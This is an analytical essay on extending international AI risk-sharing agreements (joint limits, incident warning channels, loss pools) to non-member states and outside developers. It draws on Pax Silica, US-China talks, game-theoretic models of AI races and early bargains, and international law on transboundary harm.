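# Extending agreements on shared AI risks to developers and states outside the group

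## What states share when they share AI risk, and who is left outside

States have agreed to face some dangers together, such as nuclear accidents, oil spills and epidemics, and governments are now trying this with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In a *risk-sharing agreement* on AI, states jointly limit a risk from AI, respond to it together, or divide its losses or uncertain gains. The states party to it form the *bloc*, and any other state is a *non-member state*.

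Much of the danger from AI may come from an *outside developer*, a company or laboratory that builds AI systems and is based in a non-member state. Such a developer is subject first to the law of its *home state*, which has made no commitments to the bloc. Much of the harm may also fall on people whose governments did not sign the agreement. An *extension* is any rule that binds outsiders, lets them take part, or protects them when they are harmed. Supporters justify extensions mainly by *common uncertainty*, meaning that no party knows in advance who will gain and who will suffer, and *common origin*, meaning that the risk comes from the same source or the same joint activity.

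### Three things that go by the name of sharing

Joint limits lower a common danger, and each party accepts them because the others do too. For example, after the presidents of the United States and China met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that neither should launch a major military operation without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Each military gives up a little speed in return for the other's restraint.

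Under joint warning and response, the parties tell one another when something has gone wrong or is about to, and may help contain it. This does not restrict anyone's research. The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel of this kind for AI incidents.

Dividing losses settles who pays after an accident but does not make the accident less likely. Suppose an AI agent built in one country disables hospital networks in six others. If the seven states had set up a *loss pool*, a fund that several parties pay into and that compensates victims, the hospitals could claim on it without first winning a lawsuit abroad. States can also share gains. If they cannot tell whose companies will come out ahead, they might promise one another a share of the eventual tax revenue. Both bargains are a form of insurance, and both are much easier to strike before anyone knows the outcome.

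A drafter has reason to treat warning networks, loss pools and joint limits separately, because a missing state weakens each in a different way. A warning network with gaps still helps the states inside it. If those most likely to cause accidents stay out of a loss pool, its money comes from parties that cause few of them, and a victim in a non-member state gets nothing unless the rules provide otherwise. Joint limits are the most vulnerable, because a single developer outside them can cause the accident that everyone else accepted limits to prevent.

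### Why the outsiders matter

In a hypothetical example, five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance a year of causing a serious accident that crosses borders. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. Three of the developers are based in a bloc that adopts limits halving the chance for each of them. The yearly figure falls to 1 − (0.99³ × 0.98²), or about 6.8 per cent. It would have fallen to 4.9 per cent if the limits had covered all five. But if some of the riskier work then moves to the two outside developers, raising the chance for each from 2 to 3.5 per cent, the total returns to 9.6 per cent and the bloc's limits no longer reduce the overall risk.

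The real probabilities are unknown and surely not independent. But the result depends on three assumptions that all have counterparts in the events of 2026: harm crosses borders, some developers are outside the group, and work can move.

US officials already describe AI harm as crossing borders. In the same interview, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks, though he was defending the American lead and had an interest in making that claim. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, made a similar point about American models in June. The National, a UAE newspaper, quoted him as saying that his government carefully managed the release of its most advanced models so that friends and partners did not suffer attacks "in unintended ways".

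Development of the most capable AI models is concentrated in a few states, which gives their governments power over everyone else's access. The National reported that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic, an American developer, to disable its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside the United States or out. The department cited a risk that the models could fall into the wrong hands. One government thus controlled access for users all over the world, including users in countries that had signed declarations of partnership with it.

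Companies can now move work abroad by renting computing power there. Chinese entities that could not buy the most advanced American chips could still use them in data centres in third countries, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department took steps to close that route. Developers could use the same route to escape safety limits. A state that hosts such data centres without accepting the limits would be a *free rider*, a state or developer that benefits from others' safety efforts without contributing to them. It might even earn money from the hosting.

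### Binding, including, protecting

Binding an outsider means imposing a duty it did not choose. The usual instrument is a *market-access condition*, a duty that a developer must meet before it may sell or offer its system inside the bloc. The European Union's AI Act relies on one. The American chip rule instead binds outsiders by controlling an input they need, and neither instrument gives them any say.

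Including an outsider gives it a part in the decisions. The full form of inclusion is *accession*, in which a state formally joins an agreement that others have already made. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, for example, is open to non-member states. Lesser forms include an observer's seat or a place in a technical working group.

Protecting a non-member state means treating its people as possible victims with their own right to a warning, to help during an incident, or to money afterwards. Because this requires nothing of the non-member state, it is the easiest of these rules for that state to accept and probably the hardest to justify to taxpayers in the bloc.

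An agreement can impose duties on outsiders, give them a vote or offer them compensation without doing all three. A bloc could impose safety duties on a foreign laboratory while denying its home state a vote and the laboratory's neighbours any compensation. Whether that would be fair depends a good deal on which ground the bloc invokes. Common origin is a reason to impose duties on whoever helps to create the risk, while common uncertainty is a reason to give a vote, or at least some cover, to whoever might turn out to be the victim.

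### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the largest US-led set of intergovernmental commitments centred on AI. It covers the technology's supply chains (chips, minerals, energy, data centres and the routes between them). It began on 12 December 2025, when Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed a non-binding declaration, AsiaOne reported.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* uses soft language throughout. In the copy that the Lithuanian government published, the signatories "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "intend", and the closest they come to a promise is that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the technology. The declaration does not mention accidents or loss of control over AI systems. Published versions of the text also differ, which would be a serious matter in a treaty. The version in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax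 Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* includes an extra paragraph recalling President Donald Trump's call for American leadership in economic diplomacy.

Pax Silica's membership grew quickly, and Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. A wider group of 35 economies signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership on the sidelines of its second summit in June 2026, so a state can sign a Pax Silica text without being a member. Helberg told the June gathering that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", which is close to a rejection of joint limits. Bean thinks well of the initiative but acknowledges complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

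The newest text is the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity of 15 November 2026. Its ten signatories are the original seven states plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Turkish outlet Anews relayed a *Financial Times* report that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later.

Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full declaration and the State Department's summary. The declaration uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence. The signatories declare a common understanding that two things need protection. The first is sensitive technologies, from software and materials to know-how, whose theft or transfer to "hostile actors" would give someone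 a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. The second is critical infrastructure, which covers ports, communications, energy and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories call protecting both "a shared endeavor". The declaration has no enforcement body, ratification procedure or penalty for signatories that do nothing.

Pax Silica does rather little of the three kinds of sharing. It comes closest to joint limits when participants cooperate in enforcing their own rules against "undue access, influence, or control". Those rules restrict what others can obtain but not what the participants themselves build, so they do not address dangers that begin in a participant's own laboratory. Joint warning could still come from the proposed working group on security and resilience. The other four proposed groups cover pro-innovation policy, adoption of AI in key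 sectors, supply-chain cooperation, and "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a dispatch from the Emirati state news agency, reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months.

The definitions also matter for extension because neither covers harm to states outside the group. Sensitive technologies are those whose loss or misuse would threaten "the participants", and the infrastructure is what the participants depend on. Outsiders appear in the text as possible partners or thieves, but not as possible victims.

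### China's answer

The declaration does not mention China, but most readers will have understood that it was aimed at China. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied the next day that AI is "a shared asset of humanity" and that states should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive groupings around it (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). Tseng writes for The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly hostile to the Chinese government, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) paraphrases Mao similarly.

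Mao objected to the closed-club format and called on all parties to develop and govern AI together. In the reported remarks, she did not ask for a seat or threaten a countermeasure. China's foreign and commerce ministries did oppose the chip rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A non-member state with its own frontier developers has therefore already said publicly what it dislikes about being outside, and drafters can expect the same complaint about a rule that binds its companies without giving it a voice.

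### The network of safety institutes

A quieter arrangement links the government bodies that test advanced AI models. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. They later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network is based on a mission statement and imposes no legal duties. Its members compare testing methods and run joint tests.

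The network's common methods lay the groundwork for joint warning, because two governments can only alert each other usefully if they mean roughly the same thing by a dangerous result. The network does not set limits on developers or divide losses among its members. China was not a founding member, so the network developed these methods without the state that hosts most of the leading developers outside the United States.

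### The US-China dialogue and the Shenzhen summits

The United States and China, the two governments with the most to tell each other about frontier AI, have a separate bilateral track. In May 2026, around Trump's state visit to China, the Chinese government confirmed a formal dialogue on AI governance, as South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported. Bessent spoke at the time of a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel for AI incidents, covered in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), came out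 of the same summit.

This is joint warning and response, and on paper it is the clearest case of risk-sharing described here, but it had hardly started. VOA, citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that the emergency mechanism Bessent had discussed with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng was not yet operational. The two governments still communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the two sides would use the talks in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

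Shenzhen hosted several meetings around the annual summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. Xi Jinping and Trump met on 19 November for the third time that year. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports an agreement to map out an action plan for the relationship as a whole. According to Global Times, Xi also told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

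The understanding on military decisions that Bessent reported the next day would be the only joint limit among these arrangements. But as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, no written statement from the talks includes it. Nobody outside the talks can check what counts as a "major" operation or how close to the decision the human must be, and a third state has no text to accede to.

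The Chinese, Russian and American heads of state held their first summit together on the same day. The four points of their declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full, cover reform of the United Nations, petroleum supply, international courts and nuclear risk, but not AI. In the point on courts, the three leaders call the principle of state consent "of paramount importance". They were talking about the International Criminal Court, but governments that insist on consent there are unlikely to welcome AI duties they never agreed to.

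The Shenzhen Outlook is a joint document of APEC, a forum whose commitments are voluntary. Reports differ on how much of it concerns AI. City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026), from China, describes it as a roadmap that covers AI governance, but lists no rule on AI safety among its measures. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026), from Paraguay, reports that on AI, a subject that divides China and the United States, the document contains only praise for APEC's efforts to advance discussion, such as its AI initiative. The second account fits better with Trump's position at the summit, where VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

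### Who pays

The record is thinnest on how states divide losses. Neither the *Pax Silica Declaration* nor the San Francisco Declaration has a clause on compensation, a common fund or cost sharing after an AI accident, even among signatories. Joining both would give a state no new claim on its partners after such an accident. Both texts are about supply chains, so they are not evidence of whether another treaty in force pools AI losses between states, but neither offers a model for drafting a loss pool.

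## The case for including others who face the same uncertainty

According to the argument from common uncertainty, states that do not know which of them will gain or lose from advanced AI can all prefer a fixed division to a gamble. States outside the bloc face the same uncertainty, so the members' reason for sharing with one another is also a reason for sharing with outsiders.

The case for insurance among the members is hard to fault. The claim that outsiders face the same uncertainty is weaker, because not knowing who will win the race to build the technology is different from not knowing whom it will harm. Only a few states have any chance of winning, but almost any state could be harmed, so the argument is much stronger for an outsider seeking protection than for one seeking a share of the winner's gains.

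### The veil of ignorance and early deals

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, applies this reasoning to bargains that parties might strike before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Forethought uses the phrase "shared uncertainty"; "common uncertainty" is a descriptive label, not an established term.

The paper traces the idea to a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position they will hold. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if such people maximise expected utility (their well-being in each possible outcome, weighted by its probability), they will all prefer the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of individual utilities. The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that they would be more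 cautious and make the worst position as good as possible, a rule called maximin. Forethought admits that the analogy is imperfect, because real governments already know a good deal about their own prospects.

Forethought considers three kinds of early deal:

- Deals about relative shares settle how the parties will divide resources while neither knows who will come out ahead. The main example is a promise between the United States and China to share future resources.
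- Deals about material stakes turn on how large the total will be. A party that minds risk less insures one that minds it more.
- Deals about normative stakes turn on what people later learn about morality. Someone who would care far more about having resources if moral truths exist could buy a larger share in that case and give up some in the other.

In the US-China example, each side controls 10 units of resources today and has a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to seize nearly everything. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Forethought assumes logarithmic utility, on which every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same amount. Each side would therefore value the gamble only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an even split would give each 5,000.

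That large gain depends on the utility function. A government that valued every unit equally would consider the gamble worth 5,000.5 units and see no reason to share. Logarithmic utility is plausible for a country's living standards, but less so for leaders who mainly want to be ahead of a rival.

Forethought also gives an impartial reason for such deals. If one power ends up in control, it can impose its values on everyone and leave them nowhere to escape to, whereas two surviving systems at least allow comparison and trade. Forethought thinks a voluntary bargain improves each party's prospects and hurts nobody else. But the two powers in its example divide all 10,000 units between themselves. Forethought notes that the reasoning could apply to other states, companies and coalitions, which raises the question of when the two leaders would want to include them.

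### A prize that one state can never win

Suppose three states will split a prize of 100, with 98 going to the winner and 1 to each loser. A wins with probability 0.6, B wins with probability 0.4, and C, which has no advanced developers, never wins. A's expected share is 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 1, or 59.2, and B's is 39.8. Under logarithmic utility, A would find its gamble as good as a guaranteed share of about 15.7, which is 98 to the power 0.6.

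| State | Chance of winning | Sure amount as good as the gamble | Sure share under the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 15.7 | 59.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 6.3 | 39.8 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A and B both gain a great deal from the fixed division, while C's expected share is 1 with or without it. C also cannot make the bargain more valuable to the others. The total is always 100, so once A and B have swapped their gambles for fixed shares, they have no remaining risk for C to absorb. Anything C receives above 1 reduces their shares. Uncertainty about who wins therefore gives the leaders no reason to include C, and any offer of benefits to C needs some other justification.

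The result changes if C has a real chance. Suppose C wins with probability 0.1, A with 0.55 and B with 0.35. If A and B make a deal without C, they have only 2 units to divide when C wins. If they divide whatever they hold in proportion to their expected shares, A values the two-state deal at about 41 units. A deal among all three could guarantee A 54. Self-interest would thus lead A to include a serious contender, but the incentive fades as the contender's chances approach zero.

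A state with no chance of winning might still be able to sell insurance if the size of the prize is also uncertain. In Forethought's example of a deal about material stakes, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units in a rich future and 10 in a poor one, with equal chances. Annie is risk-neutral, and Bob has logarithmic utility. If Bob gives Annie 30 units in the rich future and receives 8 in the poor one, the value of his prospects rises from 31.6 guaranteed units to 35.5, and the value of hers rises from 55 to 66. A wealthy state without an AI industry could take Annie's role and insure a bloc against disappointing returns. Most outsiders are poorer and more exposed than such a state, and would need to buy insurance themselves.

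C would do far better behind a complete veil, where each government has an equal chance of turning out to be A, B or C. The unequal prize would then be worth only as much to each government as a guaranteed 4.6 units, while an equal split would guarantee it 33.3. The equal split is the better choice under both Harsanyi's method and Rawls's. But A knows that it is not C. A drafter may well want to invoke the complete veil as a moral reason for A to be generous, but it isn't evidence that A would profit from signing.

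### A loss that could fall on anyone

Now suppose that the three states each hold 100 and that an AI accident will cost one of them 60, with each equally likely to be the victim. Without an agreement, each state has a two-thirds chance of keeping 100 and a one-third chance of falling to 40, which under logarithmic utility is worth the same as a certain 73.7. If all three agree to pay 20 towards the loss, each ends with 80 no matter which state is the victim.

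A and B both gain by including C in this bargain, even though C will never build an advanced AI system. Without C, they could form a pool and pay 30 each whenever one of them was the victim. That pool would be worth 78.8 to each of them. Adding C raises the value to 80, a gain of 1.2 each for A and B. C gains the most, 6.3 compared with standing alone.

The example assumes that the accident strikes one state at a time, because if every member suffered losses at once, none could help the others. It also leaves out the cost of running the pool, which could easily exceed a gain as small as 1.2. As a pool grows, each new member adds less to the safety of existing members, so a large bloc may see little reason to admit another small state, even when that state would gain a lot.

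Another advantage of sharing losses from new technologies is that, as the Swedish economist Göran Skogh argued, parties can do it without knowing the odds (Faure and Porrini, 2017, *Göran Skogh on Risk Sharing and Environmental Policy*). An insurer must estimate a probability to set a premium beforehand. Members of a mutual pool divide the losses afterwards, so they need only accept that they are uncertain and presume that they face the same risk. That suits AI accidents, for which no insurer has a long record of claims.

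Skogh and Hong Wu illustrated the point with a story about two ship owners who cannot buy insurance. Their ships, cargoes, crews and routes are similar, so they agree to split the loss if either ship sinks. When others want to join, the owners admit those with ships and crews of similar quality and the same destination. As the pool grows, members with more valuable cargoes take more shares. Members also begin to pay in advance, adopt common safety rules, and adjust the shares when safer members threaten to leave, until the pool looks much like an insurance company.

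### What states know about their own risk

The presumption of equal risk is fragile because a state often knows more about its own weaknesses than its partners do. States that expect the heaviest losses are the most eager to join a pool, which gives safer members a reason to leave, a problem insurers call adverse selection.

If C in the last example were instead the victim with probability one-half, and A and B with probability one-quarter each, equal payments of 20 would still leave every state with 80. But a pool of A and B alone would now be worth 83.7 to each of them, so they would rather keep C out. If C paid 30 and A and B paid 15 each, A and B would each have 85, and C would have 70, compared with the 63.2 that its gamble is worth alone. All three would gain again, provided that they agree about C's risk. If only C knows how vulnerable it is, A and B cannot set the right price and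 may refuse to deal.

Differences in risk can make companies reluctant to pool liability. Faure and Porrini describe two pools for offshore oil and gas operators that appeal to some middle-sized firms, but representatives of BP and Shell said in 2013 interviews that contributions did not vary enough with risk. The largest companies feared becoming guarantors for smaller ones. Europe's nuclear operators have no common liability pool, which Faure and Porrini attribute to differences in national safety rules. Operators of safer plants would worry about paying for accidents at the others.

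Their remedy is a mandatory minimum safety standard, which assures every member that the others have taken basic precautions. A bloc could ask the same of a state that wants to join its loss pool. For a state that hosts developers, the standard would concern how they build and test their systems. For a state that only uses AI, it would have to concern how exposed the state is to AI failures, for example whether hospitals can operate manually when their software fails. Setting the standard too high would keep out the states that most need the cover.

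Private information also undermines deals to split the prize. Forethought assumes that both powers agree on the odds, but a government that has secretly moved ahead would turn down an even split, so a government eager to sign one may look weak. The natural response is to ask for proof of how capable each side's systems are, but proof can itself be dangerous.

### When openness makes a race more dangerous

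In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states racing to create a powerful military technology, such as an advanced AI system. Each state starts with a research capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. When the winner uses the technology, it succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

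Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If its rival wins safely, the state receives 1 − η, where η stands for enmity, or how much it minds losing. State i beats state j with probability

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)).

The parameter m measures how decisive the race is. When m is low, luck matters a lot and a weak state can win. When m is very high, even the slightest lead in performance almost guarantees victory, so cutting corners becomes tempting.

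Emery-Xu and colleagues compared three situations: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, and both capabilities are public. Total ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to gamble on cutting safety. When capabilities are public, states that discover a wide gap compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety sharply to win.

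The second effect can be strong. In the limiting case, where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. When η is 0.9, the chance of disaster is 89 per cent with a lead of 0.1, 50 per cent with a lead of 0.45, and zero with a lead of 0.9 or more.

Averaged over all the possible gaps, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, private knowledge becomes safer once decisiveness, m, rises above 6. This number has no obvious counterpart in a real laboratory, so there is no direct way to tell which side of it the AI race is on. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in research or in novel fields, and high in the final stages or in established fields. If so, disclosure becomes more hazardous as the prize gets closer.

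Their historical examples show both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was a real demonstration by a close rival, and it set off the space race. These examples illustrate the model but don't test it. They suggest that a bloc should think about who is disclosing what to whom before it makes openness a condition of joining.

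The model has only two states and no agreements between them, which Emery-Xu and colleagues leave to future work, but it still bears on whom to include. They suggest that technology sharing or payments could help identify weak competitors and persuade them not to race. This gives the leaders a reason to offer something to a laggard that might otherwise take risks. Danger also rises when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, because each state then keeps less of the benefit of its own caution.

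C, which is not racing, gets nothing from any of this. Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that a disaster hurts all states equally, so C could suffer as much from the race as the two competitors. This again gives C a stronger case for protection than for a share of the prize.

### Signing too late, breaking the promise, signing too early

A deal that depends on the parties not knowing who will win has to be made before they find out. In Forethought's US-China example, the surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side gets the least it would accept. At even odds, the surplus is 98 per cent of the total. It falls to 60.2 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, 36.9 per cent at a 95 per cent chance and 8.8 per cent at 99 per cent. An even split is acceptable to both only if each side's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent.

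Forethought concludes that waiting reduces the expected surplus from an agreement, whatever the starting odds. If both sides use all their information, they cannot expect the odds to move in a particular direction. But the surplus is a concave function of the odds, so a move towards certainty reduces it more than an equal move the other way increases it. The weaker side has more reason to hurry. The stronger side may hold out, but the weaker side could offer it a larger share for signing early.

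Loss pools also become harder to agree on as states learn who is likely to be harmed. If tests revealed a serious flaw in software that only C's power companies use, A and B would no longer agree to equal payments. But states will probably stay uncertain about who will be harmed for longer than about who leads, since each new generation of AI systems can fail in new ways and new places. States that miss the chance to pool one set of risks may therefore be able to pool a later set.

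A signed bargain also has to hold when one party wants to break it. A power that could seize 10,000 units would have to settle for 5,000, and Forethought accepts that sanctions and a damaged reputation would not deter a state with a decisive advantage. The two powers could instead grow in step, so that neither could gain a decisive lead with a single act of cheating. This would work only if each could observe the other's capabilities and cared enough about future cooperation. Forethought also proposes AI systems that would enforce the terms even against the state that built them, or a jointly built force to police the agreement. Forethought is "more hopeful than not", but acknowledges that these mechanisms may seem too strange or untested to the people in charge.

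C would be in a worse position than either of the two powers, which can at least threaten each other, because it has no comparable capability and so no way to punish a broken promise. Loss pools are easier to secure than deals about future AI wealth, whose parties have nothing to deposit yet. In the example, an unharmed state owes 20, and all three states can deposit their 20 in advance, as Skogh's ship owners did.

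Forethought's main objection to early deals is that people might make enormous decisions before they are wise enough. A party might later see that its reasoning was bad even given what it knew at the time. Merely losing a bet is not the concern, since every insurance contract looks like a waste to somebody afterwards. In the 1990s the Russian government gave each citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, and they sold their vouchers for trivial sums to a small group that became extremely rich. A poor state that signed away most of its claim on future AI revenue in return for help today could make the same mistake.

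Forethought suggests testing whether the parties understand the terms, creating procedures for cancelling badly misjudged deals, and capping the share of future resources that any party may commit, with 10 per cent as an illustration for individuals. States already use an older safeguard, the time limit. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, a study of a random sample of agreements across the main areas of international relations, finds that states use time limits more when they face greater uncertainty and are more risk-averse. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. Forethought thinks this provision may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth.

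Time limits work better for loss pools than for deals that divide resources. If two powers know that such a deal will soon expire, they may race to be stronger at the next negotiation, because the new terms will favour the stronger one. Members of a loss pool have much less to gain from racing. They can use each renewal to adjust contributions to what they have learned about one another's risks, and to admit states that they first turned away because nobody could estimate the cost of covering them.

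## The case for including those from whom the risk comes

According to the argument from common origin, a bloc has reason to reach outsiders who help to create a risk or who depend on the same source of it. The argument has three versions, which bring in different outsiders:

- On the polluter-pays version, whoever creates a risk should answer for it, wherever they are based. This brings in outside developers and their home states.
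- On the partnership version, states that built a market or a technology together owe each other a share of its costs. This brings in suppliers of chips, data centres and capital, even if they have no developers of their own.
- On the shared-exposure version, states that rely on the same few AI models will suffer the same failures and should prepare for them together. This brings in states that use AI without building it.

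The polluter-pays version has the most legal support and is the only one that protects victims who had no part in the technology. Shared exposure gives states good reason to warn each other, but not to pool their losses, because they would all make claims at the same time.

### Answering for a risk one creates

Polluter-pays reasoning is familiar from debates on climate change. *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, an article from Lund University, applies it to AI as the "contribution principle", under which an agent that caused a bad outcome must put it right in proportion to its contribution. It also discusses a benefit principle, under which those who profit from a harmful activity should help pay for the harm, and a position principle, under which those best able to act should do so, whoever caused the problem. All three principles apply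 to a leading developer, which creates the risk, earns money from it and knows its own systems best.

In the earlier example of five developers, each with a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a serious accident, the two outside the bloc account for two-fifths of the risk. If the bloc halves the risk from its three members, the outsiders account for 4 of the remaining 7 percentage points, or 57 per cent. A more careful bloc therefore has a stronger claim that outsiders should pay most of the cost of any accidents that still happen. Real shares of a risk would be much harder to establish, and weak evidence about who caused what would weaken any claim based on a contribution principle.

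### What the law asks of a home state

Under the no-harm rule in international law, states have a duty to keep activities on their territory from causing serious harm in other states. In the best-known case, fumes from a privately owned smelter in Canada damaged farmland in the US state of Washington, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible. A government may therefore have to answer for harm caused by a private company. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and the home state of an outside developer may refuse to.

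The *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that develops and codifies international law, set out the preventive side of this duty. The articles cover lawful activities that risk significant harm abroad through their physical consequences. They would cover an AI system that wrecked the turbines of a foreign power station, but might not cover one that emptied foreign bank accounts. A state must take appropriate measures to prevent the harm or reduce the risk, but it does not have to guarantee that no harm occurs.

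That leaves a gap when an accident happens in a state that took proper care. The Commission addressed this gap in 2006 with eight principles on allocating loss, which appear in full in the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006). The principles cover compensation even when nobody has broken the law.

The principles place the first responsibility on the operator, meaning anyone in command or control of the activity when the incident occurs. The operator should be liable without proof of fault and should carry insurance or some other financial security. If the operator's money and any industry fund fall short, the state of origin should make sure that more is available. The state of origin is the one that has the activity on its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. A victim can be a person, a company or a state, and the principles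 rule out discrimination by nationality, domicile or residence. They do not make a victim's claim depend on whether the victim's government has joined an agreement.

AI development could qualify as a hazardous activity without amendment, because the term covers any activity that involves a risk of causing significant harm. The definition of damage fits less well. It covers harm to people, property and the environment, and the reasonable costs of responding. If an AI agent disabled a foreign hospital network, the patients' injuries and the cost of the emergency response would count, but the sales a nearby business lost during the outage probably would not.

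The principles have little legal force. The UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006) records that the Commission had recommended a convention based on its 2001 articles but asked only for an endorsement of the 2006 principles. Nearly every clause about money uses "should". The firmer "shall" appears in less expensive commitments, such as the state of origin's duty to promptly notify any state that an incident is likely to affect. A drafter can borrow this structure for an AI agreement but cannot present it as an existing legal obligation of home states.

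### A duty to regulate that may already exist

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the bolder legal claim that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. If this is right, a bloc that asked an outside government to control its developers would be asking it to fulfil a duty it already has.

Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying action against serious and irreversible harm. The principle is best known from environmental law, but they argue that it is now a general principle of international law and covers any existential risk. They also appeal to the right to life. Its ban on arbitrary killing restrains only a state's own agents, but states must also protect people from threats that private companies create.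 They treat the right to life as customary law, which binds even states that have not signed a human rights treaty.

How much this helps a bloc depends on how strictly one reads the precautionary principle. On the strict reading, developers would have to understand the dangers of their systems before selling them. Druzin and colleagues draw here on Judge Weeramantry's 1995 opinion in New Zealand's case against French nuclear tests. He wanted to shift the burden of proof because the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. AI laboratories fit that description well, but the opinion was a dissent. On the weaker reading, the principle only permits states to regulate. A bloc could use that permission to defend its own restrictions, but the permission would not oblige an unwilling home state to act.

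Opponents of precaution say that the benefits of AI are certain while the existential risk is speculative, so regulation should wait until governments know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that the main environmental texts call for cost-effective measures but do not require their benefits to exceed their costs. They add that these opponents rely on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's criticism of precaution, but that Sunstein accepts precaution for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

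This is a better answer to the objection about costs than to doubts about the law. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal limits are still disputed, and they propose that litigants test their argument before human rights bodies. A win there would not settle who pays after an accident, because the argument concerns preventing mass death, and many of the losses that a pool might cover would be financial. A bloc that wants a home state to regulate would do better to write the duty into an agreement than to assume the state already has it.

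### Partners in a joint product

The partnership version rests on reciprocity, the idea that people who jointly provide something valuable owe each other a fair return. *A more just union* (Sangiovanni, 2021) applies this idea to the European Union.

Sangiovanni's main opponents tie duties of economic equality to coercion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for example, holds that people have such duties only when a common authority forces rules on them and acts in their name. Since no world government does this, states would owe each other much less. Sangiovanni asks readers to imagine a just state whose police and army are disabled for several years by a terrorist attack. Citizens keep paying taxes and obeying the law out of solidarity. Although no one is coerced any longer, the poorest citizens surely keep their claim to a fair share of what society produces. Sangiovanni concludes that the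 claim comes from the collective goods that citizens provide for one another. If so, the absence of a common government does not settle what states that build AI together owe each other.

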